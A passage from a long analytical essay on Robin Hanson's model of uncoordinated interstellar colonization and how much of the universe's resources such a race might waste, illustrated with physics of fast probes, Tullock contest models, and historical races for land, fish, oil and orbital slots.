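Hanson's 2008 book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* nevertheless describes colonists who have fallen far behind as increasingly desperate and willing to try any long shot. The two claims are compatible, because the value of a landing rises more and more steeply towards the front. Suppose a landing is worth 8 units at the front, 2 units 50 light years behind it and 1 unit 100 light years behind it. A colonist 50 light years behind can keep her 2 units, or take an even chance of either catching up or dropping back to 100 light years behind. The gamble is worth 4.5 units on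 average, so she takes it.

Colonists are also strangely patient. Once the expansion has settled into a steady wave, the value of a landing depends only on its distance from the front. A landing a million years from now is worth as much as one today if each is equally close to the front when it happens. Colonists therefore don't discount returns that keep pace with the wave, however long they take, but they do discount returns that stay in one place, because the front moves away from them. A colonist might fund research that improves seeds in a million years (if technology could still improve) and still ruin an oasis that she could have lived on for just as long.

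In the competition between savers, patient people grew rich and could eventually spend their money on whatever they chose, but on Hanson's frontier patience serves only further expansion.

### What the wave leaves unused

Colonists in a steady wave will not accept growth below a certain rate. They leave alone resources that support only slower growth, and they never colonize some oases. They use up the resources that let a seed grow quickly into a launching site. In *Burning Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list post about the paper, Hanson (1999) gives the example of seeds that grow faster on comets than on asteroids. A wave of them might leave behind plenty of asteroids but few comets. In the paper itself, Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but mostly spares the slow-burning trunks.

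Large engineering projects would often be too slow to be worth the wait. Colonists might never build collectors to capture most of a star's light, or extract much of its mass. This agrees with a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1 percent of each star's light. Hanson therefore thought it possible that a wave of colonists had already passed through our region and missed the solar system.

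Astronomers could check the hypothesis's predictions. There should be a wall of fresh colonization somewhere, though perhaps very far away. Resources that support fast growth should be rarer near us than physics alone would suggest, and there may be abandoned mines, launchers and wrecked seeds. An untouched solar system is weak evidence for the hypothesis by itself, because other models can explain it too. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes models in which settlements don't last forever, which also leaves unvisited regions between clusters of inhabited worlds.

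The region behind the front probably would not stay empty. In *The Great Filter*, an essay from the same year, Hanson (1998) expected expanding life to fill almost every niche, and inferred that no such expansion had reached us because the sky looks dead. In the colonization paper, he names slower waves as perhaps its most serious omission. A second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79 percent of the first one's speed, would reach about half as much space (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). Its colonists could live on resources that the first colonists found too slow. When critics pressed him on the mailing list in 2000, Hanson said that every niche probably fills eventually, and asked how long that takes.

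The cryptographer Hal Finney raised the more basic objection that once a colony has no hope of reaching the front again, selection for speed no longer affects it, so nothing favours colonies that keep chasing. Hanson (2000), in *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, compared such colonists to people trapped in a submarine on the sea floor, who keep trying to get out even when rescue is impossible, because their ancestors survived by trying and they can't be sure that it's hopeless. The comparison makes it plausible that stragglers would inherit the urge to chase the front, but it doesn't show that all of them would, and a few who settled down could repopulate a region.

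Hanson accepted much of this in the 2008 chapter. He wrote that if colonies sometimes leave behind a few settlers who give up on the race, the regions far behind the front change from "dead and empty to lively and full". He considered such exceptions likely because selection acts only weakly against them. In the worked example, a colony that leaves a thousandth of its resources to such settlers slows its lineage by only about a hundredth of a percent.

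Hanson also assumes that defending even a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Settlers who stay can therefore keep their homes for a long time, and their values may depend on fairly arbitrary choices their ancestors made at the front. This gives values other than expansion another chance to take hold, although the settlers inherit an oasis without its best resources. They also descend from colonists selected for speed, so they might want little besides a chance to move on again.

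### Life at the front and the crucial era

The word "hardscrapple" in the chapter's title means tough and without luxuries. Frontier colonies strip their oases as fast as they can and devote almost nothing to comforts that would slow them down. Hanson compares their lives to those of wild animals and of most people in history, who lived at subsistence level, but says they can still find value, nobility and happiness. He says he intends neither praise nor a warning. The model supports neither, because it predicts how colonists use their resources but not what their lives feel like.

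Human concerns might not survive such a journey. Hanson suggested in 2000 that a large seed could easily carry plenty of extra information, but that selection might strip a small seed of "a memory of human desires". Shulman's reply therefore depends on the seeds being large. If a seed weighs no more than a grain of pollen, the smallest size Hanson considers in the chapter, instructions to create happy lives could be a real burden.

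Competition at the front could also encourage some cooperation. Hanson imagines "threads", which are groups of related colonists who follow one path outward, keep rivals off it and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Successful threads would gradually take over more of the frontier. Their members would waste less on competing with one another, but the threads would still race each other.

Whether any of this happens depends on coordination during the crucial era. According to the chapter, this era begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, colonists who break the rules risk defeat by richer and more advanced ships sent after them. As growth at home slows, such reprisals get harder. Once enough colonists with different personalities are far enough away and moving fast enough, threats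 and rewards from the centre no longer affect what they do.

Hanson's earlier result about launch dates implies that colonists who want to stay at the front should leave when growth at home slows. The centre also begins to lose its power over them at that point, so a society that waits for the first serious departures before agreeing on rules may have very little time left.

Hanson imagines an extreme case of successful coordination, in which a stable central government keeps all colonists close to one standard personality for a million years. If they all wanted to expand slowly, they would. On the mailing list, Hanson had rejected the idea that intelligent or compassionate colonists would avoid the race without such help. He argued that avoiding it depends on whether they can coordinate and commit themselves.

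### What the model proves

The conclusions do not all rest on the same assumptions, and some need much more than a frontier without property rights.

| Conclusion | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| The fastest sustainable strategy takes over the front | Inherited differences between colonists, many generations, no enforcement of claims to empty oases |
| On average, one seed per oasis survives | The same, plus a nearly flat front |
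| A trillion plain seeds are worth a million tougher ones | The same, plus constant mortality |
| Colonists leave home only once growth there slows | Constant mortality or a steady wave, plus first colonists who already behave like later ones |
| Colonists have unlimited patience for returns that keep pace | A steady wave, plus stragglers who keep the preferences of the front |
| Large regions stay nearly empty | Stragglers who keep chasing, very few settlers, and no slower wave close behind |

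If the front is round rather than nearly flat, the space ahead of it keeps growing, and colonists have to slow down a little so that more than one seed per oasis survives to fill that space. Mortality also can't be constant throughout the wave. Hanson points out that if it were, risk-neutral seeds behind the front would always prefer to fly on to less crowded regions, and none would ever land.

Even selection for fast colonists requires many generations. Crossing the 100,000 light years of the Milky Way in flights of 30 light years takes more than 3,000 generations, enough for small differences in speed to matter. But Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that probes able to fly very long distances without stopping would need few generations. If each flight covered 10,000 light years, ten would be enough to cross the galaxy, and the first colonists' values might change very little. Hanson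 explicitly assumes that the fastest way to go far is to stop often. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that all his assumptions together would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now.

The model doesn't calculate what share of the universe's resources the colonists use up, though the paper's title suggests that a race would burn most of them. R(s) covers only the resources a colony can put to use before launch. If those resources are a ten-thousandth of the matter in a star system, a colony can spend them all on seeds, lose all but one seed, and leave nearly all of the system untouched. If the colony can convert most of the system into fuel before launch, the same equation describes an enormous loss.

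Hanson's model describes uncoordinated expansion that lasts long enough for selection to shape it. *Against the Empire* (2008), an essay opposing interstellar expansion, therefore goes too far when it calls his scenario "almost a reductio ad absurdum for expansionism". Settlers who divided the oases among themselves before leaving, and could enforce the division, would have no reason to race for them.

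## How much of the universe's resources a race would use up

The philosopher Toby Ord used to think Hanson was probably right that settlers who didn't coordinate would squander most of a galaxy. After looking into the question, he lowered his estimate of the chance that Hanson was right to about 30 percent. He had overlooked that Hanson never estimated the loss, which could be less than a millionth of the total, and he suspects most readers overlooked this too.

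In Ord's example of a small loss, settlers use only the starlight emitted during the race. Suppose the race across the Milky Way lasts 100,000 years, and settlers capture everything a star like the Sun radiates in that time. That is about a hundred-thousandth of the light the star gives off in 10 billion years, and less than a hundred-millionth of the energy contained in its mass. A race can use up much more only if settlers have both a reason to spend more and a way to turn stars into fuel quickly.

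### What speed costs

At 90 percent of the speed of light, a probe's kinetic energy is about 1.3 times the energy contained in its mass. Going faster takes much more energy and saves less and less time.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Kinetic energy per unit of rest energy | Years to travel 100,000 light years | Years saved over the previous row | Launch mass per tonne of payload | Total resources per tonne of payload |
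|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 111,100 | – | 4.4 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 101,000 | 10,100 | 14 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 100,100 | 910 | 45 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |

The last two columns include fuel for braking. They use a formula from Sandberg for a perfect engine that turns all its fuel into light, and they assume that the launcher wastes no energy either. If β is the speed as a share of light speed, then

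braking factor = √((1 + β) / (1 − β))

launch factor = 1 / √(1 − β²)

total resources per unit of payload = braking factor × launch factor = 1 / (1 − β)

Each extra nine in the speed, such as going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light, takes ten times as many resources and cuts the remaining delay behind a beam of light by about nine tenths.

The fuel these multiples imply is small compared with the mass of a star. Sandberg counts about 10 billion stars in the galaxy that a civilization might want to reach, and the heaviest payload he mentions is 500 tonnes. Sending one such payload to each of those stars at 0.999 of light speed would take less than a ten-thousandth of the mass of the Moon. If settlers spent the whole mass of the Sun on the same payloads, the probes would in theory cross the galaxy less than a hundredth of a second behind light, but nobody would burn a star, let alone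 a galaxy, to go that fast.

Worse engines would need much more mass, but the conclusion would be the same. A fusion rocket needs about 4.6 billion tonnes of launch mass to bring one tonne of payload to a stop from 99% of the speed of light. Reaching every star in the galaxy that way would take about 27 Earth masses, which is less than a hundredth of a percent of the Sun's mass.

In an online exchange that included Ord, Wei Dai at first drew the opposite conclusion from the same physics. A racer has to go faster than its rival to win, and the energy needed to do so grows without limit as speeds approach that of light. This argument has some force, because if the first to arrive takes everything, a lead of one day is worth as much as a lead of 10,000 years. Equal rivals could therefore keep using more energy to outpace each other for as long as a faster probe was possible.

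Dust and gas would probably limit a probe's speed long before it ran out of fuel. A 30-gram probe that hits a 2.5-microgram dust grain at more than about 13 percent of light speed receives enough energy to break every chemical bond in it, even if it is made of diamond. Heavy probes can survive such grains, but interstellar gas still heats them. At 87 percent of light speed, it heats the front of a probe more than 30 times as strongly as sunlight heats a surface near the Earth. On Sandberg's figures, a one-metre cube reaches the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed. A thin rod flying end-on could reach about 99.995 percent, which would use up roughly 18,000 times the mass of its payload in total.

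Racers could go faster by carrying heavier shields, and Sandberg grants that this could in principle use up any amount of material. But he expects radiation, and eventually drag from the background light of the universe, to limit their speed. Once both sides reach that limit, putting more resources into speed gains them nothing.

### Few long flights instead of many short ones

In Hanson's frontier model, settlers use up each oasis to reach the next. A star that nobody launches from loses nothing this way, so the damage depends on how many stops settlers need to make.

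In 2013, Armstrong and Sandberg argued in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilization could use modest amounts of energy and resources to launch a project to colonize the entire reachable universe. In their scheme, one solar system sends a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe copies itself on arrival and sends the copies to that galaxy's stars. The essay *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* reports that their estimates of the time needed to launch all the probes range from six hours to about 11,000 years. The estimates assume that settlers capture much of the Sun's output, and even 11,000 years of sunlight is only about a millionth of what the Sun emits in its lifetime.

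Speed matters more between galaxies than within one, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes can reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and 4.13 billion at 99 percent of it. So even a civilization without rivals has good reason to send fast probes. But Armstrong and Sandberg showed that such a project is possible, and did not work out how rivals would behave.

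Ord thinks that settlers could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, and that this would be more efficient than many short ones. With so few stops, selection among rival lineages would have few chances to act. If one lineage founded 1 percent more colonies at each stop than another, its colonies would be only 2 percent more numerous after two stops, but would outnumber the other's by about 9 trillion to one after 3,000.

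He considers selection a bit more of a problem for journeys between galaxies. Sandberg mentions the large voids between galaxy clusters, roughly 330 million light years across, as a plausible distance between stops. A lineage that reached the edge of the accessible universe would then make nearly 50 stops, and the same 1 percent advantage would make it 60 percent more numerous, which is enough to matter but far from a takeover.

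Stopping to refuel also lets probes travel farther, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows them. A probe that sets off at half the speed of light can go 86 percent farther if it refuels every billion years. The extra fuel is modest, since each stop has to relaunch only one probe, or a few if some are likely to fail on the way.

Rivals have a stronger reason to stop and gather resources early on. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources sends probes to a target 200 light years away at 83 percent of light speed, and they arrive after 240 years. The poorer group can manage only 55 percent of light speed and would need about 360 years. But if it first settles nearby space and uses what it finds there as fuel, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it has to gather for at least seven years but no more than 40. The richer group could do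 the same, and would then win again.

So competition can make people use up resources near home that they would otherwise have saved. But in Sandberg's calculation, the distance they need to gather from grows only with the cube root of the energy they want. A hundred million times as much energy requires a region only 464 times as wide, which is small compared with the space the probes can reach.

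### A contest in which both sides burn half of what they own

Dai accepted that his argument about speed was inconclusive and argued instead that settlers who can't usefully fly faster can still send more colony ships, with warships to escort them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had argued that a tiny fraction of resources is enough to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more resources wouldn't help. Dai replied with a small model in which burning more always helps.

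Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If A burns an amount a and B burns b, A gets the share a/(a + b) of the new galaxy. A therefore ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

If A burns a little more, it loses that amount, and its share of the new galaxy grows at the rate b/(a + b)². A stops when this rate falls to 1. The players are identical, so a = b, which gives a/(4a²) = 1 and a = 1/4. Each player burns half of what it owned, and they split the new galaxy evenly. Both finish with three quarters of a galaxy. With a promise not to compete, each would have finished with a whole one.

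Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, and it extends easily to n players. Each burns (n − 1)/n² of the prize, so that

total spending = (n − 1)/n × value of the prize

Ten rivals together use up resources worth 90 percent of the prize, and a hundred use up 99 percent. If they start with equal shares of the first galaxy, they always have enough resources to do this.

A loss equal to the whole prize is still only part of the total. Dai's two players burn half a galaxy out of two, or a quarter of the total. Even with an unlimited number of rivals, a single contest of this size destroys at most half. To lose most of the universe this way, players have to compete repeatedly, using what they won in earlier rounds. The next table shows the share of the total, including the first galaxy, that they burn if they fight over several equal galaxies in turn.

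| Rivals | After one contest | After 10 contests | After 100 contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 10 | 45% | 82% | 89% |
| 100 | 50% | 90% | 98% |

A very large prize also limits the share of resources wasted, because the players can burn only what they already own. If the two players were fighting over 1,000 galaxies at once, they would want to burn 500, but together they own only one. They would burn all of it and lose about a thousandth of the total. A race that starts from a single solar system and divides up the universe in one round therefore can't waste much of the universe, however desperate the rivals are.

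The model's most questionable assumption is that doubling one's spending always doubles one's odds against a rival. The physics of speed suggests much weaker returns. If a player's odds rise with spending to the power k, total spending becomes

k × (n − 1)/n × value of the prize

In Dai's model, k is 1 and two players use up 50 percent of the prize. If k is 0.1, doubling the spending improves the odds by only about 7 percent, and the players use up 5 percent of the prize. If k is 0.001, they use up 0.05 percent. Greenblatt and Dai are therefore arguing mainly about the size of k, and the model can't settle that because Dai chose the value of k.

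The players also have equal resources. Sandberg finds that when one group is richer and everyone can see it, the richer group can send a faster probe to every target its rival aims for. The rival then has little reason to race. Waste is more likely when the sides are evenly matched, or when each can hide its resources.

### More ships and war over each system

Sandberg allows two cases in which launching enormous numbers of probes makes sense. One is a journey so dangerous that nearly all of them fail, as in Hanson's model. The other is a race in which both sides have reached the speed limit, so that each extra probe is a "lottery ticket" that might arrive slightly ahead or survive when the competitor's probe fails. Dai's contest resembles the second case.

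If a single probe is reliable, sending more soon adds little to the chance of reaching a system. If each probe has a 90 percent chance of arriving, three give a 99.9 percent chance that at least one arrives, and a thousand more add almost nothing. An opponent's thousand probes don't reduce that chance. But if both sides' probes arrive together, someone has to decide who owns the system, and the number of probes would matter again in a fight.

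In a fight over a star system, it could be worth sending an enormous number of ships. A thousand years of light from one Sun-like star would supply enough energy to send 2.7 trillion payloads of 500 tonnes at 0.99 of light speed. If a side with half the ships at a system usually gets half the system, even the trillionth ship is worth sending, because a new star is worth vastly more than the resources used to send one ship. Ord agrees that battles over newly settled systems might lead to a result like Hanson's, but he doesn't know whether the argument works.

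The worry that a race would use up much of the universe's resources would be easier to dismiss if attackers could not expect to profit. Sandberg assumes that whoever holds a system can destroy its resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would use up resources and gain none. This should deter anyone who wants the resources, though not someone who wants the owner gone. The threat also works only after a settler has built enough to carry it out. A newly landed probe can't blow up a star, so the most dangerous period is just after arrival, when both fleets are there and neither can make the threat.

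Greenblatt expects negotiation to prevent most of this waste because he thinks few of the parties will have locust-like values. Dai answers that negotiation can still end badly for the more careful side. In his example, A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0, while B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruining both. If A passes, B gets the same choice. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

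B would press the button, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders immediately. Neither side burns any resources and the outcome is efficient, but B gets everything because it cares less about ruin. So a large share of resources can survive a race even when only a small share goes to good ends.

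### How quickly a star can become fuel

The arguments for large waste all depend on settlers burning stars while the race is still on. Left alone, a star like the Sun converts less than a tenth of a percent of its mass into light over its whole life. One of Ord's reasons for doubt is that a star's long-term energy is difficult to use up quickly. Another commenter in the exchange with Dai added that the frontier may be far away by the time settlers have slowed down and begun to harvest the space between the centre and the edge.

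Dai replies that direct flights may have a limited range, perhaps ten times the usual distance between neighbouring galaxies. Colonies in the middle would then have plenty of new targets just within reach. He also suggests that settlers might turn matter into energy by feeding it to small black holes, which should give off their mass as Hawking radiation. If both are possible, the race has many rounds with plenty of fuel for each, and under these conditions his contest destroys most of the total resources.

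Converting the Sun's mass into energy within 1,000 years would mean handling the power output of about 15 billion Suns for the whole period. Known physics doesn't rule this out, but nobody has shown how to build anything that could do it. A conversion that took 100 million years would be far too slow for a race across one galaxy, though perhaps not for one across billions of light years.

*Relativistic Colonization* proposes probes that avoid stopping by collecting matter and copying themselves in flight. The copies spread out and reach all of a galaxy at about the same time. Such a swarm could claim most of the galaxy even if a rival probe, which lands at one star first and sends copies to the others, set out 10,000 years earlier. The essay concludes that settlers who follow their own incentives would burn much, perhaps most, of the resources within reach as rocket fuel.

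Conservation of energy and momentum would make this kind of refuelling wasteful. Matter in space is nearly at rest, and the probe has to bring whatever it keeps up to its own speed. Even a perfect engine can do this only by turning most of the matter into light and sending it backwards. The probe can keep at most 1 divided by the braking factor, or about 7 percent of the matter at 0.99 of light speed and 2 percent at 0.999. The rest becomes exhaust, and the author isn't sure how much of its energy anyone could still use.

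It is unclear how much matter a probe could collect this way. At 0.99 of light speed, it passes the width of the Sun in less than five seconds, which leaves no time to take a star apart. Interstellar gas is easier to collect but extremely thin. At the density Sandberg uses, a probe that crosses 100,000 light years meets less than one kilogram of gas per square metre of its front. A magnetic scoop could collect gas from a wider area, but the drag would slow the probe.

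A probe that stops at stars instead has to take detours. One critic of the essay pointed out that a probe flying straight at 0.99 of light speed can arrive before one that flies at 0.999 but stops along the way. The faster probe loses if its route is more than about 0.9 percent longer, even before counting the time it spends at each stop. The author conceded that probes might do best to stop rarely. If so, rivals would compete mainly to make fewer stops, which would leave more stars unburned.

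A race could waste resources by using them too early, as well as by burning too much fuel. Sandberg argues that most of their value lies in the far future, when a colder universe should allow far more computation for the same energy, and that early use could lose a factor of 10³⁰. If waiting is worth that much, settlers who use up their stars early for fear of losing them could waste nearly everything, even if they launch no extra ships. Sandberg doesn't expect the launches themselves to waste significant resources, but he warns that there could be major waste if settlers lose contact before anyone has set good ground rules.

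## How races for unowned resources have ended on Earth

People have raced to claim unowned farmland, fish, oil and satellite positions, and in some cases they found a way to stop racing. Much of the waste in these races came from claimants arriving too early.

The economist Yoram Barzel worked out why in 1968, for inventions whose first inventor gets a patent. *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, by the economist Haddock, applies the same reasoning to frontier land. Suppose a farmer's tools and labour earn 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West they would earn 100 this year, rising by 10 each year. The best time to move is in ten years, when the western plot would also earn 200. From then on it earns a growing surplus over the East, which at a discount rate of 10 percent is worth 1,100 at the date of the move.

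If the plot goes to whoever occupies it first, somebody will move a year early and accept a loss of 10 to secure it. Somebody else will then move two years early, then another three, until a farmer moves today. Her yearly losses of 100, 90, 80 and so on, with interest, add up to exactly 1,100 by the tenth year, so the new land has made nobody richer. This is the same rent dissipation as in Dai's contest over galaxies, though nobody here has spent anything on speed or weapons.

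When returns rise by a fixed amount each year, claimants arrive 1/r years too early, where r is the discount rate. At 10 percent they arrive ten years too early, and at 2 percent, fifty. So the patient owners who end up with most wealth would, because of their low discount rates, be the first to rush for land nobody can use profitably yet.

One solution is for the state to claim the land and auction it. Bidders then pay roughly what the future surplus is worth, and the winner has no reason to move in early. But a state can only auction something it can describe. As Haddock points out, nobody in the 1700s could have sold rights to the radio spectrum. When a resource is hard to find, a first-come rule at least rewards the search. Leonard and Libecap conclude in *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* that first-come water rights in the American West were efficient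 compared with the feasible alternatives, partly because they encouraged people to look for good places to divert a river. Star systems are more like the western plot, since astronomers can list many of them long before anyone can reach them.

### When a race wastes little

The farmers in Haddock's example are all equally good at claiming land. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, show how much this affects the outcome. In their model, a claim costs C once and then yields an income that grows at a rate g, while the interest rate is r. A claimant without rivals waits until the yearly income reaches rC, the yearly interest on C. Equal rivals claim as soon as it reaches (r − g)C, when the claim is first worth what it costs.

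In an invented example, making a claim costs 1,000, the interest rate is 5 percent and the income from the claim grows by 3 percent a year. A claimant without rivals waits until the income reaches 50. Rivals with equal costs arrive when it is 20, about 30 years earlier, and gain nothing. But a claimant with a lower cost only has to arrive just before her closest rival. The table shows what she loses by having to hurry if that rival's cost is 1,000, with both values given as of the date when the income reaches 20.

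| Her cost | Income at which she would claim without rivals | Value of the claim without rivals | Value she keeps in a race | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 326 | 0 | 100% |
| 800 | 40 | 378 | 200 | 47% |
| 600 | 30 | 458 | 400 | 13% |
| 400 | 20 | 600 | 600 | 0% |

In the last row she would have claimed on that date anyway, so she loses nothing to the race. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) argues that the law tends to exploit this by assigning possession when claimants differ most.

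Some models even predict no race if claimants know each other's costs, because the weaker ones stay out. That seems more plausible for a patent race, where a laggard can't catch up, than for an empty plot, which a weaker claimant could occupy if the stronger one waited too long. An advantage also disappears if rivals can buy or imitate its source. Digital minds that could copy each other's skills and designs might be nearly equal, so a race among them could waste more than most human races have.

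### Homesteads

Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler in the United States could get 160 acres for about 10 dollars in fees by living on the land for five years. Settlers eventually received about 250 million acres this way. *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) criticized homesteading for causing a wasteful race, but other economists have argued that the waste was small.

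The Oklahoma land rushes offer a more direct test, because thousands of people raced for surveyed plots. Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, collected the times and locations of more than 73,000 claims from five rushes and one lottery. If racing uses up the value of land, people should travel faster where the land is better or racing is easier, and Allen and Leonard found both effects. This supports the mechanism, but speed alone doesn't show what share of the value was lost. Bohanon and Coelho (1998), in *The Costs of Free Land*, could say only that settlers lost some, if not all, of the gains from free land.

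Popular accounts of the Oklahoma land rushes probably exaggerate the waste. *How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings* (2020) compares these accounts with land records and censuses and finds that the accounts greatly overstate how many people took part. If fewer people raced and went home with nothing, the losers wasted less in total.

Early settlement may also have had a benefit beyond farm profits. In *Why the Rush?*, Allen and Leonard (2026) argue that homesteading established American sovereignty without military force by filling the frontier with settlers, and that the government therefore wanted them to come early. But this can't be the whole explanation, because about 69 percent of all homesteads date from 1895 to 1930, when no rival power threatened the region.

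The land also already belonged to Native Americans, who had been there first, but the law did not recognize them as owners. Haddock concludes that a first-come rule depends on what he calls mightiest possession, because somebody has to be strong enough to decide whose arrival counts.

### Fishing seasons of a few days

For decades, managers of Alaska's halibut fishery limited the total catch and closed the season once boats had reached it. This protected the fish but gave each crew a reason to catch as many as possible before the others did. The season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 in 1980. By the late 1980s, thousands of boats were racing each other for two or three days a year. In that time they landed the entire commercial limit of about 43 million pounds, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing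 Quota Program*.

In 1995, managers gave each quota holder a fixed share of the total catch. Holders could no longer lose fish to faster boats, and the season grew to about eight months. *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* reports that the number of halibut boats had fallen from 2,057 to 1,090 by 2010. Enforcing these rights was cheap compared with the value of the catch, since a charge of 1.9 percent of that value recovered the scheme's costs in 2009.

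Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compared 121 fisheries that had quotas known as catch shares with about 11,000 that did not. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below a tenth of its past maximum. By 2003, about 27 percent of the fisheries without catch shares had collapsed, roughly twice the rate among those with them.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Governments don't choose fisheries for catch shares at random, and a small catch may reflect a strict limit rather than a shortage of fish. In a 2010 study of 15 North American schemes, the ecologist Timothy Essington found that catch shares made fisheries more stable from year to year and reduced the amount of fish thrown back, but did not improve the average state of the fish populations.

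The evidence that catch shares slow the race is better. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, matched each of 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar one that didn't, and compared the timing of their catches before and after the change. Birkenbach's account of the study, *New evidence that catch shares slow the “race to fish”*, reports that crews took about one month longer on average to land 80 percent of the catch. This design addresses a problem with the Alaskan figures, since a longer legal season does not by itself show that crews slowed down.

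In a handful of the 39 fisheries, the catch became more concentrated in time. These were mostly fisheries for cheaper species in waters where crews also held quotas for more valuable ones. Birkenbach suspects that the crews caught the cheap fish quickly to have more time for the others. A month is a modest change compared with the one in Alaska, where the race had been unusually extreme.

### Oil under many owners

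An oil field often lies under land that belongs to many people. Under the traditional American rule of capture, the oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, so each owner has a reason to drill extra wells and pump quickly before the neighbours drain the field. This race wastes effort, and fast pumping can also reduce the value of what the field yields. Lueck and Miceli distinguish it from a race for land, where claimants waste effort but leave the land intact.

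The obvious remedy is to run the oil field as a single unit and divide the profits. The economists Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins studied why owners often failed to agree to this. All the owners would gain, but their shares depend on how much oil lies under each property, and those with good positions hold out for more. In 1975, fields run as single units produced only about a fifth of the oil in Texas and less than two fifths in Oklahoma.

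In Wyoming the figure was about four fifths. Much of the oil there lies under federal land, where the government encouraged companies to form units before they drilled. It was much easier for them to agree then than it would have been after the first few wells, because nobody knew yet who had the best position.

### Positions above the equator

The closest case in space is the geostationary orbit, a ring about 36,000 kilometres above the equator where a satellite stays over one point on the ground. Satellites that use the same radio frequencies must keep apart. If they need two degrees between them, the ring has room for 180. No country owns any of it, but operators who register a position and frequency with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, get priority over later ones, which Lueck and Miceli count as first possession.

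Registering a position costs far less than launching a satellite, so the race became one to file registrations. In 1988 Tonga, which had no satellites, applied for 16 positions. After other operators objected, it settled for six and leased some of them to foreign companies. The ITU now cancels a registration if no satellite uses it within seven years. This discourages hoarding, but it can also push operators to launch before they need to, the same problem as with Haddock's premature farm.

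Poorer countries objected that all the good positions in geostationary orbit would be gone before they could use them. In 1976, eight equatorial countries claimed the parts of the orbit above their territory, but other states refused to recognize the claim. A milder demand succeeded, and the ITU now reserves at least one position for each member country in some frequency bands, whether or not the country has a satellite.

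The ITU can't fine anyone or remove a satellite. Operators mostly follow its rules because interference usually harms both sides, and because they need licences from governments that belong to the union. Both reasons depend on conditions near Earth, where every operator has offices and customers on the ground and a signal reaches its satellite in about an eighth of a second.

### Commons without a state

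Some groups have ended a race without any authority above them. Besides the fishers of Alanya, Elinor Ostrom studied the Swiss village of Törbel, which ruled in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A villager's supply of winter fodder was easy to check and hard to fake. The official who caught an offender kept half the fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations. In the irrigated fields around Valencia, farmers take water in turn, and each farmer is watched by the next in line. Fines were usually small for a first offence and rose for people who kept cheating.

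Lueck and Miceli describe a trade-off in the size of groups that share a resource. More members make it easier to keep outsiders away, but each member also uses the resource. Equal shares work best among similar members, because otherwise the most productive do too little and the least productive too much. Inequality, which reduces waste in a race, therefore makes a commons harder to share.

Ostrom's groups depended partly on states. She found that they lasted longer when governments at least respected their right to make rules, and a village with no legal standing might have struggled to keep a powerful outsider off its pasture. Settlers on the American frontier had this problem. *Change in Private Property Institutions* describes how their claim clubs defined property rights without the state but eventually needed its power to get legal title.

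Nineteenth-century whalers show that a group can settle disputes over a resource without ending the race for it. Far from any court, they agreed that a whale belonged to the crew whose harpoon line still held it. For aggressive sperm whales, the crew whose harpoon struck first kept its claim as long as it stayed in pursuit. These rules prevented fights over individual whales, but nobody owned a whale before it was harpooned, so every crew still had a reason to get there first.

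The difference between whaling and halibut fishing was what people could know and enforce. Biologists could estimate how many halibut there were, managers knew who held quotas, inspectors could check the fish at the dock, and the government could punish anyone who landed more than his share. Whalers had no agreed limit and no way to keep new ships out. Owners of an oil field know who their rivals are, but often can't agree on what each of them has. In Valencia the farmers did the watching and punishing themselves, which was possible because they were few, the water ran in open channels and nobody could move his farm.

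So a group sometimes needs no authority above it, but it needs a way to detect and penalize cheating. Bostrom's argument for a singleton is weaker where neighbours can police each other.

### The race for the rights themselves

Property rights can also move the race to the period before the rights are assigned. Managers who introduce quotas often base them on past catches. Suppose they announce that they will use each boat's average catch over the next three years, and that the right to catch one pound of fish a year is worth $10. An extra pound caught in any of those years raises the boat's average by a third of a pound, which earns it about $3.33 worth of quota. Crews will then catch fish at a loss of up to that amount per pound, although this doesn't increase the total quota.

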